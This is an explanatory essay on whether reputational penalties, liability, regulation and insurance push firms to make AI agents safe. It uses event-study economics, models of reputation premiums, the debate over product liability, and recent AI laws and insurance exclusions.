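# Does reputational damage discipline firms that deploy unsafe AI agents?

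## How a damaged reputation could make a firm more careful

Reputational discipline is the pressure on a firm to avoid doing harm because people who hear of the harm may stop dealing with the firm. Customers can buy elsewhere, suppliers can ask for cash in advance, staff can leave, and investors can pay less for its shares. Economists and legal scholars have studied this pressure for decades, mostly in cases of accounting fraud, faulty products and stolen data. The same question now arises for firms that hand work to AI agents: does fear of a damaged reputation give them enough reason to make the agents safe, or does the law have to provide it?

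An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, with little step-by-step human direction. Processing refunds is an everyday example. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, announced new agent features for Amazon Connect Customer, its customer-service product, on 30 November 2026. AWS had already said in *Amazon Connect at re:Invent 2025* that such systems would understand, reason and act toward goals on their own.

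A shoe retailer that lets such an agent issue refunds is the deployer, the firm that uses an agent in its own business or offers it to its customers. AWS is the vendor, the firm that supplies the model or agent software. One firm can be both. Amazon says Connect grew out of the technology behind its own retail customer service, which it now sells to other companies. There are two firms to blame if a refund agent makes a mistake at the shoe retailer, but only one if it happens in Amazon's own shop.

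Suppose that over a weekend the retailer's agent pays refunds to fraudsters, turns down honest claims and sends some customers' home addresses to strangers. This is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm. The retailer will face direct costs: repairs, compensation, legal fees and fines. It may also suffer a reputational penalty, which is the value it loses, beyond those direct costs, because customers, partners, staff or investors trust it less. A refund to an angry customer is a direct cost, but if that customer never buys shoes there again, the lost profit is part of the reputational penalty.

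Discipline is a change in what the firm does about safety, caused by an actual or expected penalty. The retailer could lose a tenth of its customers and keep running the same agent with the same settings. Management might put the incident down to bad luck, the fix might cost more than the lost customers were worth, or the executive who would have to pay for it might expect to leave before the next incident. Conversely, a retailer that fears bad publicity might have a person check every large refund from the first day and never suffer a penalty. Losses after incidents, or the lack of them, are therefore weak evidence of whether reputation makes firms careful.

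### When a precaution pays

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for reputation to do the job alone. Take one precaution, such as the human check on large refunds. It costs *c* and lowers the chance of an incident by *d*. If an incident does total harm *H*, counting everyone who suffers it, then society gains from the precaution when

*d* × *H* > *c*

The firm does a different sum. Let *R* be the reputational penalty for an incident that everyone who matters to the firm has heard of and blames entirely on the firm. Most incidents fall short of that. Visibility is the chance that an incident becomes known to the people whose trust the firm needs. Attribution is the share of the blame for a known incident that falls on the deployer, as opposed to the vendor, a careless employee or the customer. If reputation is its only incentive, the firm pays for the precaution when

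*d* × visibility × attribution × *R* ≥ *c*

Here is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution, *c* | $0.4m |
| Fall in the chance of an incident, *d* | 0.02 |
| Total harm from an incident, *H* | $50m |
| Penalty for a known, fully attributed incident, *R* | $30m |
| Visibility | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.6 |

The precaution costs $0.4m and prevents $1m of expected harm (0.02 × $50m), so society should want it. But it saves the firm only $0.18m in expectation (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $30m), so the firm declines. If nothing else changed, *R* would have to reach about $67m for the firm to take the precaution, which is more than the total harm from the incident.

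Low visibility and attribution explain that last comparison. If both were 1, a $30m penalty would be more than enough, with an expected saving of $0.6m. Raising only visibility to 1 gives $0.36m, just short of the cost, and raising only attribution to 1 gives $0.3m. The public is angry enough in this example, but half the time it never learns of the incident, and when it does, it places two-fifths of the blame elsewhere.

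Direct costs can also make the check worthwhile. The firm needs to expect a loss of $20m per incident to justify installing it ($0.4m ÷ 0.02), and reputational damage accounts for $9m of that. If courts, regulators and repairs cost the firm another $11m on average, it would install the check. So a reputational penalty too weak to work alone may still make a firm more careful when combined with legal liability.

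This calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that the penalty is proportional to blame and that managers weigh losses as shareholders would. Customers may instead completely forgive a firm for a small share of the fault and punish it disproportionately for a large one. The calculation also doesn't rule out excessive caution. If the public panics over a trivial fault, it could push a firm into precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

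The threat of reputational damage also gives a firm a reason to keep incidents from becoming public, which shrinks its expected penalty without making anything safer. If the chance of an incident is 5 per cent a year before the precaution, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $30m, or $0.45m a year. Halving visibility, for instance through confidential settlements, would save $0.225m a year, while the safety check saves only $0.18m.

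### Reading a penalty off a share price

Nobody can observe *R* directly. Researchers usually estimate what bad news costs a firm with an event study, which estimates how far the news moved the firm's share price beyond what the market's movement predicts. The reasoning is that a share price reflects the profits investors expect, so if they think customers will leave, the price falls at once, long before the sales figures come in.

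In an event study, the researcher first sets the event date. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, define this as the day the market first learns of the event, which for an AI incident may be weeks after the agent did the damage. They also advise keeping the event window, the run of days under study, as short as possible, because a long window includes other news.

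Next comes the estimation period, a stretch of ordinary trading that shows how the share usually moves with the market. Say the retailer's share tends to move 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market. If the market rises 0.5 per cent on the day the refund story breaks, the predicted return is a gain of 0.6 per cent. The share in fact falls 0.4 per cent. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, here −1.0 per cent. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, write the same thing as an equation: the return on share *i* on day *t* is *R<sub>it</sub>* = *K<sub>it</sub>* + *e<sub>it</sub>*, where *K* is the return that the model predicts and *e* is the abnormal part. (Their *R* is a return and has nothing to do with the penalty above.)

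The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over the window to get the cumulative abnormal return. If the abnormal return was −0.2 per cent the day before because the story leaked a little, −1.0 per cent on the day, and −0.1 per cent the day after because a few slow investors sold, the total is −1.3 per cent.

The last step is a significance test, because share prices also move for no identifiable reason. The researcher divides the cumulative abnormal return by its standard deviation, which measures how much such a sum normally varies without an incident. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent a day, and the days are independent, the standard deviation over three days is about 2.6 per cent (1.5 times the square root of 3). A fall of 1.3 per cent is half of that, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. This is why event studies average over many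 firms. With sixteen similar incidents, the average fall would just pass the usual test, which requires that chance alone would produce so large a result less than 5 per cent of the time. Real studies need corrections to this simple test, for instance because prices become more volatile around bad news.

Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, followed these steps for 167 cyber incidents at 73 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. They used a three-day window and predicted each share's return from the market's return and the gaps in returns between small and large firms and between cheaply and expensively valued ones. For data breaches, they found an average loss of 1.3 per cent, which in their main estimate is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

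The choice of benchmark matters because an incident at one firm can affect the value or sales of others, an effect called spillover. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, which announced delays to its next-generation chips in July 2020. Intel's shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose. An industry index that included AMD would have risen as well, so a model using that index would have predicted too high a return for Intel and overstated the damage. If an incident instead lowers rivals' share prices, the study understates the damage. News about AI is especially prone to spillover. When the AI company Anthropic released a plug-in for legal work in February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell, though none of the three had made an announcement. Johannesson and colleagues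 suggest leaving the affected rivals out of the index, or using the whole market as the benchmark, to see whether the result changes.

### What is left after the bills

An abnormal return measures the whole loss that investors expect, including fines and compensation. Researchers convert this percentage into money and subtract every non-reputational loss they can quantify. The remainder, called the residual, is their estimate of the reputational penalty.

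A firm worth $10bn whose shares show an abnormal return of −1.3 per cent has lost $130m of market value. If investors expect direct costs of $90m, the remaining $40m is the reputational penalty. The calculation should subtract the costs investors expected at the time of the news, which may differ from what the firm eventually pays.

The best-known application concerns accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms that faced US enforcement actions for misstated accounts from 1978 to 2002. For each firm, they added up the abnormal returns on the days when news of the case came out, converting each day's return into dollars using the firm's market value the day before. Firms lost 38 per cent of their value on average. Expected legal penalties accounted for 8.8 per cent of the loss.

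Karpoff and colleagues also deducted the correction of inflated share prices before attributing the rest of the loss to reputation. When a firm has inflated its accounts, its share price is inflated too, and would fall once the truth came out even if everyone still trusted the managers. In their example, the market values a firm's $100 of assets at one and a half times book value, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the shares rise to $165, and exposure brings them back to $150, a correction of $15. To estimate this correction for real firms, they multiplied each firm's largest annual write-off during the case by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry. It came to 24.5 per cent of the loss. They attributed the 66.6 per cent left after all the deductions to reputation.

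AI incidents call for a similar correction, but it will be harder to make. When the refund agent fails, investors may conclude that the retailer will have to rehire staff it had planned to do without. The shares would then fall because the technology is worse than investors had believed, which is neither a direct cost nor a loss of trust. No write-off in the accounts measures this loss in value, so a residual calculated without the correction would wrongly include all of it as reputational damage.

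Any error in the figures used to calculate a residual also affects the residual itself. If the direct costs in the $10bn example were really $110m, the reputational penalty would be $20m instead of $40m. The share-price figure is even less certain. The standard error of Celeny and colleagues' data-breach estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly $70m for a $10bn firm, which is more than the entire $40m residual.

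The $40m residual corresponds to attribution × *R* in the condition for discipline, because investors mark a firm down according to how far they hold it responsible. It still has to be multiplied by visibility, because an event study covers only incidents that investors heard about. With the earlier values, 0.02 × 0.5 × $40m is $0.4m, exactly the price of the precaution, so a firm that expected a penalty of this size would be indifferent between taking the precaution and skipping it.

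This method requires a share price, so it leaves out private firms and public bodies, which include many of the organisations that could deploy an AI agent. Celeny and colleagues began with 270 incidents and ended with 167, partly because they had to drop firms that were unlisted or worth less than $300m. Karpoff and colleagues had share returns for only 424 of their 585 firms.

Share prices already reflect the incidents that investors expect. As Kothari and Warner point out, the abnormal return captures only the unanticipated part of an event. If investors think a careless firm has a 60 per cent chance of suffering a $100m incident, its market value is already $60m lower, and the incident reduces it by only another $40m. Firms with the worst reputations may therefore appear to lose little from an incident.

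A large firm's loss can also be too small to distinguish from normal daily movements in its share price. The $130m that took 1.3 per cent off a $10bn firm would take 0.0065 per cent off a firm worth $2tn, which is about the size of the largest vendors and deployers of AI agents. With the daily variation assumed above, a researcher would need some 600,000 such incidents to detect the effect, even though shareholders would lose the same $130m each time.

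### Where the views part

Some scholars think reputation is the main discipline on firms. Jonathan Karpoff, the accounting-fraud study's first author, told the University of Washington that what keeps people honest in business "is largely the discipline provided by the market". Others want heavier legal penalties. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) describes both views and argues that they miss how the law helps the market to discipline firms. It argues that litigation matters partly because it brings out information. The post criticises the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, for letting defendants settle without admitting or denying the allegations, because such settlements leave the public knowing too little. *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct* accepts the standard premise that companies change their behaviour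 to keep a good reputation, and argues that reputation could discipline them better than it has.

People on each side of this debate could accept the condition for discipline but would fill in different numbers. Someone who trusts reputation has to believe that *R*, the reputational penalty, is large. Its size depends on how hard markets punish data breaches, product recalls and AI failures, and on how long customers remember. It also depends on who is harmed, because bystanders, the people or organisations harmed by an agent who are not customers or partners of the firm that runs it, have no business to withdraw. Someone who wants the law to produce information is mostly worried about visibility, meaning who finds out about the harm. Attribution depends on whether people blame the deployer or the vendor when an agent that one firm built does harm in another firm's name. Even if all these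 numbers favour discipline, it is uncertain whether firms that have suffered the penalty go on to take more care.

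## The case that reputation is enough

The argument for a large *R* starts from repeat business. A firm that sells to the same customers year after year loses future profit if it lets them down. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how large that profit must be to keep a firm honest. They deliberately chose a hard case, in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers care only about money.

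In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers can spot very bad quality before they pay, but they can't distinguish between higher levels of quality. They talk to one another, so if a firm cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next purchase and none comes back. Klein and Leffler show that this threat isn't always enough to keep a firm honest, because competition can drive the price down to the cost of production. A firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, so it does better to cut quality, keep the saving and close. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so the better product never reaches the market.

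A higher price solves this problem. If customers pay more than it costs to supply good quality, the firm has a premium to lose every year. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money".

### How large the premium has to be

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price that each level of quality must command. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, has a formula simple enough to work by hand. Let *p* be the price, *k* the cost of supplying the promised quality, *k*<sub>0</sub> the cost of supplying the lowest quality, and *i* the interest rate per period. An honest firm earns *p* − *k* now and in every later period. A firm that cheats earns *p* − *k*<sub>0</sub> once and then nothing. Honesty pays when

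((1 + *i*) / *i*) × (*p* − *k*) ≥ *p* − *k*<sub>0</sub>

which simplifies to

*p* − *k* ≥ *i* × (*k* − *k*<sub>0</sub>)

The premium in each period has to be at least the interest on the one-off saving from cutting quality.

Suppose a vendor rents out a refund agent by the year. Supplying the agent costs $100,000 a year per client with thorough testing and staff who watch for errors, and $60,000 without them. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the premium must be at least $4,000 (0.1 × $40,000), so the price must be at least $104,000. At that price, cheating and honesty are equally profitable. Cheating brings in $44,000 once ($104,000 − $60,000), while honesty brings in $4,000 a year starting now, which is also worth $44,000 today. At $105,000, honesty is more profitable. Much of the theory's appeal is that a modest mark-up, here 4 or 5 per cent, can secure good behaviour without the courts.

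Rivals can't easily compete the premium away. In Shapiro's model, nobody believes a newcomer's promises, so it has to charge the low-quality price for high-quality work until it has proved itself. In this example, it would lose $40,000 per client in its first year and then earn $4,000 a year, a 10 per cent return on its investment. Klein and Leffler add that established firms compete by spending on things that are worthless without a good name, such as logos, advertising and carpets cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral because a firm that cheats loses its value.

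The lost premiums are one source of the reputational penalty *R*. A premium of $4,000 a year, paid indefinitely, is worth $40,000 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, so a vendor with 500 such clients would lose $20m if they all left.

The premium is small in this example because clients discover poor quality within a year and the vendor expects to trade forever. The table relaxes these conditions one at a time. Its rows use Shapiro's formulas, except the row on closure, which extends the same calculation.

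| Situation | Premium needed per client per year |
|---|---|
| Clients learn the true quality after one year | $4,000 |
| Clients learn it after three years | $13,200 |
| Clients have a one-in-four chance of learning it each year | $16,000 |
| Clients learn it after one year, but the vendor has a 30 per cent chance of closing each year anyway | $22,900 |
| Clients learn it after one year, and a trial before purchase exposes any version that costs less than $90,000 to supply | $1,000 |

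In this model, reputation can still work when clients discover bad agents slowly or only some of the time, but clients must pay more to keep firms honest, and at some point they will prefer a cheap, bad agent or none. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, accepts that reputation works imperfectly, because it rewards good quality after a delay.

### How much safety lawsuits add

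In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) question how much safety product liability, which makes manufacturers pay when their products injure customers, adds to what market forces and regulation already achieve. For example, electronic stability control helps to stop cars skidding. If drivers will pay for it, or a regulator requires it, manufacturers will install it even without the threat of a lawsuit.

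Polinsky and Shavell's evidence on markets is a collection of cases. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982, and Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 per cent after an E. coli outbreak in 1996. Buyers also reward safety. Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly because its planes carry a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to be strongest for widely sold products, which journalists and regulators watch closely, and weak when harm is small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or hidden.

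Researchers have tried to measure what lawsuits add to safety by studying industries in which liability grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s. Makers of small aircraft spent $24m on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210m in 1986. The aircraft's fatal accident rate had been falling since 1950, but it fell more slowly after 1970. John Graham, who studied US road deaths from 1950 to 1988, found no detectable benefit from liability. Lawsuits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine did not become safer. Liability raised its price twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

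Polinsky and Shavell weigh this small or absent benefit against the legal costs. One survey they cite found that injured people receive 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay. They compare the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for a withdrawal of $100.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, dismissed the sales figures as anecdotes and pointed out that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. They also argued that lawsuits help journalists and regulators discover dangers, so abolishing them would weaken the market forces that Polinsky and Shavell rely on. They considered aircraft and vaccines odd test cases, because a plane maker would try hard to prevent crashes under any law. Interviews with executives in 1983 had found that liability influenced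 product design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often found its signals unclear.

Goldberg and Zipursky mainly objected to where Polinsky and Shavell placed the burden of proof. A handful of studies with crude data had found no clear effect, and Polinsky and Shavell treated this as a weakness of the law rather than of the data. Goldberg and Zipursky added that even if liability and regulation overlap, this is no more a reason to drop liability than to drop regulation.

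Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, replied that they had called liability for widely sold products "often unwarranted" but had never proposed abolishing it for all of them. They noted that their critics had cited no study in which liability reduced accident rates, and had called the case for liability easy without discussing its costs. They argued that if lawsuits taught buyers about danger, accident rates should have fallen as lawsuits multiplied, but the studies show no such fall. They also distrusted surveys of executives because two that the Conference Board, a business research group, ran in consecutive years in the 1980s had produced markedly different results.

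Polinsky and Shavell are right that nobody in this exchange produced evidence that liability reduced accidents. But the studies could easily have missed a real effect. Graham based his measure of liability on a count of reported court cases, and he counted deaths but not injuries. He also judged in his case studies that lawsuits had sometimes sped up safety improvements, though none had depended on them.

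More importantly, these studies can't show that reputation is enough, because they can't show what market pressure would achieve by itself. Small aircraft, cars and vaccines all have a federal safety regulator, and the studies tested whether more lawsuits improved safety on top of regulation and market pressure. A US retailer can deploy a refund agent without anything like the certificate that an aircraft design needs.

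### Carrying the argument over to AI agents

Agents nonetheless suit the theory in several ways. Polinsky and Shavell say their method applies to services as well as products, and a vendor usually supplies an agent as a service. The vendor's clients are businesses that pay repeatedly. If they paid by the month and discovered poor quality within the month, the premium in the example would fall from $4,000 a year to about $320. A retailer can also run last year's refund requests through a new agent and compare its decisions with the correct ones. Public tests that compare rival agents help firms without the staff to do this. If the agent performs poorly, the retailer can hire another vendor or have employees do the work again.

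Supporters can also argue that courts may be bad at judging new technology. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a novel product can be safer overall and still pose new kinds of risk. If courts are harsher on unfamiliar risks, liability discourages the safer product. An AI refund agent might make half as many mistakes as a human clerk, but if some are mistakes no clerk would make, those are the ones likely to end up in court.

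Firms tell investors that AI could damage their reputations. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the stock-market regulator. The share of firms that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. In a sample of the statements that the researchers read closely, reputation was one of the main themes, but firms named legal and competitive risks most often. Many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about how the firm was reducing the risk.

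When a firm lists reputational damage as a risk in its annual report, that is weak evidence that reputation drives safety. Shareholders may sue a firm that leaves out a serious risk, so it has a legal reason to list reputational damage whether or not its managers worry about it.

Reputation is enough only if buyers can observe quality, the people harmed are the buyers, the firm expects to stay in business, and rivals are safer.

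**Buyers can observe quality.** This assumption holds well for everyday mistakes but badly for rare, serious ones. A trial will expose an agent that gets one refund in twenty wrong. But if an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 2,000 conversations has only a 2 per cent chance of catching it. Experience after purchase is not much more informative. In the earlier example, a precaution cut the yearly chance of an incident from 5 to 3 per cent, so a careless firm would go a year without an incident 95 per cent of the time and a careful one 97 per cent. A vendor can also change the underlying model after the client has tested it.

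**The argument assumes that the people who suffer the harm are the buyers.** This is true when the agent pays fraudsters, because the retailer loses the money. But when the agent turns down honest claims, the retailer saves money and its shoppers lose out. The shoppers didn't choose the agent and can't test it, and many of them rarely ask for a refund. The retailer will press its vendor to fix the fault only if it expects enough shoppers to notice and leave. Bystanders have even less influence, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures bystanders.

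**The firm expects to stay in business.** Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows a firm's final year, no premium can keep it honest. The firm has nothing to lose in that year, so buyers won't pay for quality then. That leaves it nothing to lose in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end weakens the incentive less, but a start-up with a 30 per cent chance of closing each year still needs nearly six times the premium of a vendor that expects to last. Established vendors with many products fit the assumption much better.

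But a software vendor can copy an agent for many new clients before its reputation suffers, and a firm that cheats collects the premium on those extra sales too. Klein and Leffler calculate that at an interest rate of 5 per cent, raising the premium still deters cheating as long as cheating doesn't increase a firm's sales by more than 20 times what an honest firm would sell. A vendor that has to connect its agent to each client's payment system is unlikely to grow that fast, but one selling a cheap agent that anyone can download might.

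A client's threat to leave a vendor is credible only if it has a safer alternative. If several vendors build their refund agents on the same underlying model, the agents may share the same faults, and a retailer that switches could pay to reconnect its systems and still get the same mistakes. The retailer could go back to human clerks, but once it has let most of them go, the vendor can be fairly sure that it won't.

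## The case that reputation needs the law behind it

If buyers can't test an agent properly or leave its vendor, something else has to make the vendor careful. People make two separate arguments for using the law. Some want lawsuits and safety rules to cover harm that reputational damage doesn't punish. Others think the public misjudges firms unless courts and regulators uncover the facts.

Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, made the first argument long before he and Polinsky questioned product liability. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Polinsky and Shavell's doubts concern widely sold products, whose victims are mostly customers and can stop buying. *liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) summarises the general theory, in which victims have no contract with the firm that harms them, just as pedestrians have none with a passing driver.

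### Firms that can't pay

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when society should rely on lawsuits after the harm and when on rules before it. Lawsuits do badly if the firm couldn't pay for the harm or if its victims might never sue. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put this into a formula. A firm that fears only lawsuits chooses its precautions to minimise

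cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Lawsuits are unlikely when many people each lose a little. An agent that wrongly refuses $30 refunds to 100,000 shoppers does $3m of harm, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $30. Lawsuits are also unlikely when victims can't trace the harm. Someone whose address reaches a fraudster may never learn which of a dozen shops leaked it, and without knowing that, they can't sue the shop or avoid it.

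Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only half the victims sue, doubling the damages restores a firm's incentive to prevent harm, unless the firm couldn't have paid the original sum.

Suppose a start-up with $5m in assets deploys an agent that could do $100m of harm. A precaution costs $0.4m and lowers the yearly chance of that harm from 5 to 3 per cent, so it prevents $2m of expected harm. But the start-up can't lose more than its $5m. Even if every victim sues, the precaution saves it only $0.1m (0.02 × $5m), so the start-up won't buy it. It would need $20m in assets before the threat of a lawsuit made the precaution worth buying.

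The start-up also has a reputation to lose. Suppose its future profits are worth another $10m today. A $100m judgment would close the firm and wipe out both those profits and its $5m in assets, so the most it can lose is $15m and the most the precaution can save it is $0.3m. Public anger can't add to that loss, because the judgment already takes everything the firm has. The answer would be different if the future profits were worth $50m. Shavell's problem is therefore worst for small vendors with modest prospects or a good chance of closing anyway.

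The type of liability matters too. So far the start-up has faced strict liability, which makes it liable for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that negligence can make poorer firms careful, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability. If courts require the precaution, buying it removes the firm's entire 5 per cent risk of losing its assets, instead of cutting that risk by two percentage points. A firm with $8m would then buy the precaution to avoid an expected loss of $0.4m (0.05 × $8m), but the $5m start-up still wouldn't.

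The start-up is also unlikely to insure itself. Full cover without the precaution would cost about $5m a year (0.05 × $100m), which is everything it owns, and 95 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Legislators can require firms to buy insurance or hold a minimum of assets, two remedies that Shavell (2005) examined. If the insurer can see whether a firm has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium by $2m for a firm that has, which makes the precaution well worth its $0.4m cost. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and cover makes the firm less careful.

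A safety rule works even when a firm has few assets, because a regulator can forbid a start-up to operate without the required precaution. But regulators know less than firms do about each firm's risks, so in Shavell's 1983 model they have to set one standard for everyone. A shop whose agent can refund at most $50 would then take more care than it should, while a bank whose agent moves millions would take too little. Shavell's answer is usually to combine regulation with liability. The rule sets a minimum level of care, which can be lower than under regulation alone because the fear of lawsuits leads riskier firms to exceed it. Where firms are too poor to fear lawsuits, only the rule has any effect. Shavell's argument therefore supports regulation at least as much as litigation.

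### Getting the facts out

In *Reputation Through Litigation* (2016), law professor Roy Shapira objects to treating reputation and the law as alternatives. He later expanded the argument into a book, *Law and Reputation*. According to its chapter *How the Legal System Affects Reputation* (2020), people think less of a firm when they hear bad news about it, then revise their opinion again after lawsuits and investigations produce new facts and make existing ones more credible.

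Lawsuits do more to explain how harm came about than to reveal wrongdoing in the first place. In a study of financial misconduct that Shapira cites, they helped to reveal the wrongdoing in only 73 of 1,099 cases. But in the US, each side can demand the other's documents before a trial, a stage called discovery. Journalists can't do this, and the internal emails it produces may show what managers knew and when.

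Polinsky and Shavell used Odwalla's contaminated juice to show that markets punish unsafe products, and the case is also one of Shapira's main examples. Odwalla's managers said they couldn't have foreseen the contamination, and people were inclined to believe them because the company was known for its social responsibility. In Shapira's account, the public stopped trusting the company only after the victims' lawyers obtained documents showing that managers had known of the danger and ignored warnings.

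The facts can also clear a firm. In the 1980s the TV programme *60 Minutes* broadcast claims that Audi cars accelerated by themselves, and Audi's reputation in the US collapsed. Under cross-examination, the driver featured on the programme admitted telling police that she had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The US road-safety regulator concluded that the cars did not accelerate by themselves, and Audi quoted the regulator's report in newspaper advertisements.

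More accurate blame can make a precaution worth its cost, even if the public gets no angrier. When the public put 60 per cent of the blame on the shoe retailer whether or not it took the precaution, the precaution saved it only $0.18m a year. Suppose instead that an investigation follows every incident that becomes known, and that the retailer gets all the blame without the precaution and 20 per cent with it. With everything else unchanged, the expected penalty is $0.75m a year without the precaution and $0.09m with it, so the precaution saves $0.66m, which is more than its $0.4m cost.

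A firm with damaging documents has good reason to settle before anyone sees them, as Shapira accepts. The settlement pays the victims and keeps the documents private, but the customers who would have learned something from them have no say. Managers may also settle to protect themselves when a trial would have helped the company. Shapira would like judges to give fuller reasons when they approve settlements of class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many victims.

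A settlement can still be informative. When the investment bank Salomon Brothers agreed to pay $290m over its traders' misconduct, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission blamed individuals and praised the new management. Investors reacted very positively, despite the size of the fine.

Shapira relies mostly on well-known cases and interviews, which can't show how often the facts come out. Even when the facts do come out, they may not reach the public. A judge criticised Disney's directors over a $140m severance package but cleared them of breaking the law. Disney announced strong profits at the same time, and newspapers reported a good day for the company.

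### Fines and audits for AI

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines. Article 99 allows up to 7 per cent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €35m, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and up to 3 per cent or €15m for breaches of most other duties. For small firms, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers companies that train the most capable models, known as large frontier developers, and have annual revenue above $500m. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and can be fined up to $1m for a first violation.

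| Maximum fine | Firm with $600bn in annual sales | Start-up with $2m in annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | $42bn | $140,000 |
| EU AI Act, most other duties | $18bn | $60,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m, if it is a frontier developer | None |

Amazon's sales exceed $600bn a year, so it takes in $1m in less than a minute. The EU's figures are maximums, and regulators may fine companies far less. In 2023, Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2bn, about 1 per cent of its revenue, under a privacy law that allows fines of up to 4 per cent.

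The AI Act also punishes breaches of particular duties, whether or not they cause harm. Refund agents aren't on its list of high-risk systems. The main rule for them is that shoppers must know they are dealing with an AI, so the retailer's agent could comply and still turn down honest claims all weekend.

Victims who want compensation need a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and Shapira's argument depends on that power. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it wouldn't help a shopper who lost only a refund.

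Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can find a fault before it harms anyone, without waiting for a victim to sue. But neither state law covers retailers, or start-ups that build agents on somebody else's model.

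Even a $1m fine could hurt a large vendor if damaging facts came out with it. Salomon's investors evidently cared more about what the regulator said than about the $290m.

### Insurers back away

Insurers could do some of a regulator's work, since they have their own money at stake and can charge careless firms more. But in 2026 many began to exclude AI instead. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that general liability policies used to cover AI losses because nothing in the wording ruled them out. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm arising out of generative AI.

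The broadest AI exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower exclusions and quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. By August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. No state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

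Lyons thinks the insurers have a real problem. One badly calibrated camera system on a production line can pass thousands of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base a price.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were more often clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI agents than excluding agents from cover. But most cyber policies are written for security breaches, and an agent can leak data through access the firm deliberately gave it. Some insurers may also refuse to treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI failures such as false output.

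Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in October that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $10m to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. Shavell expects insurance to make firms careful when the insurer can see what the client does, as Harbor would. Harbor would need much larger backers to pay for a $100m loss.

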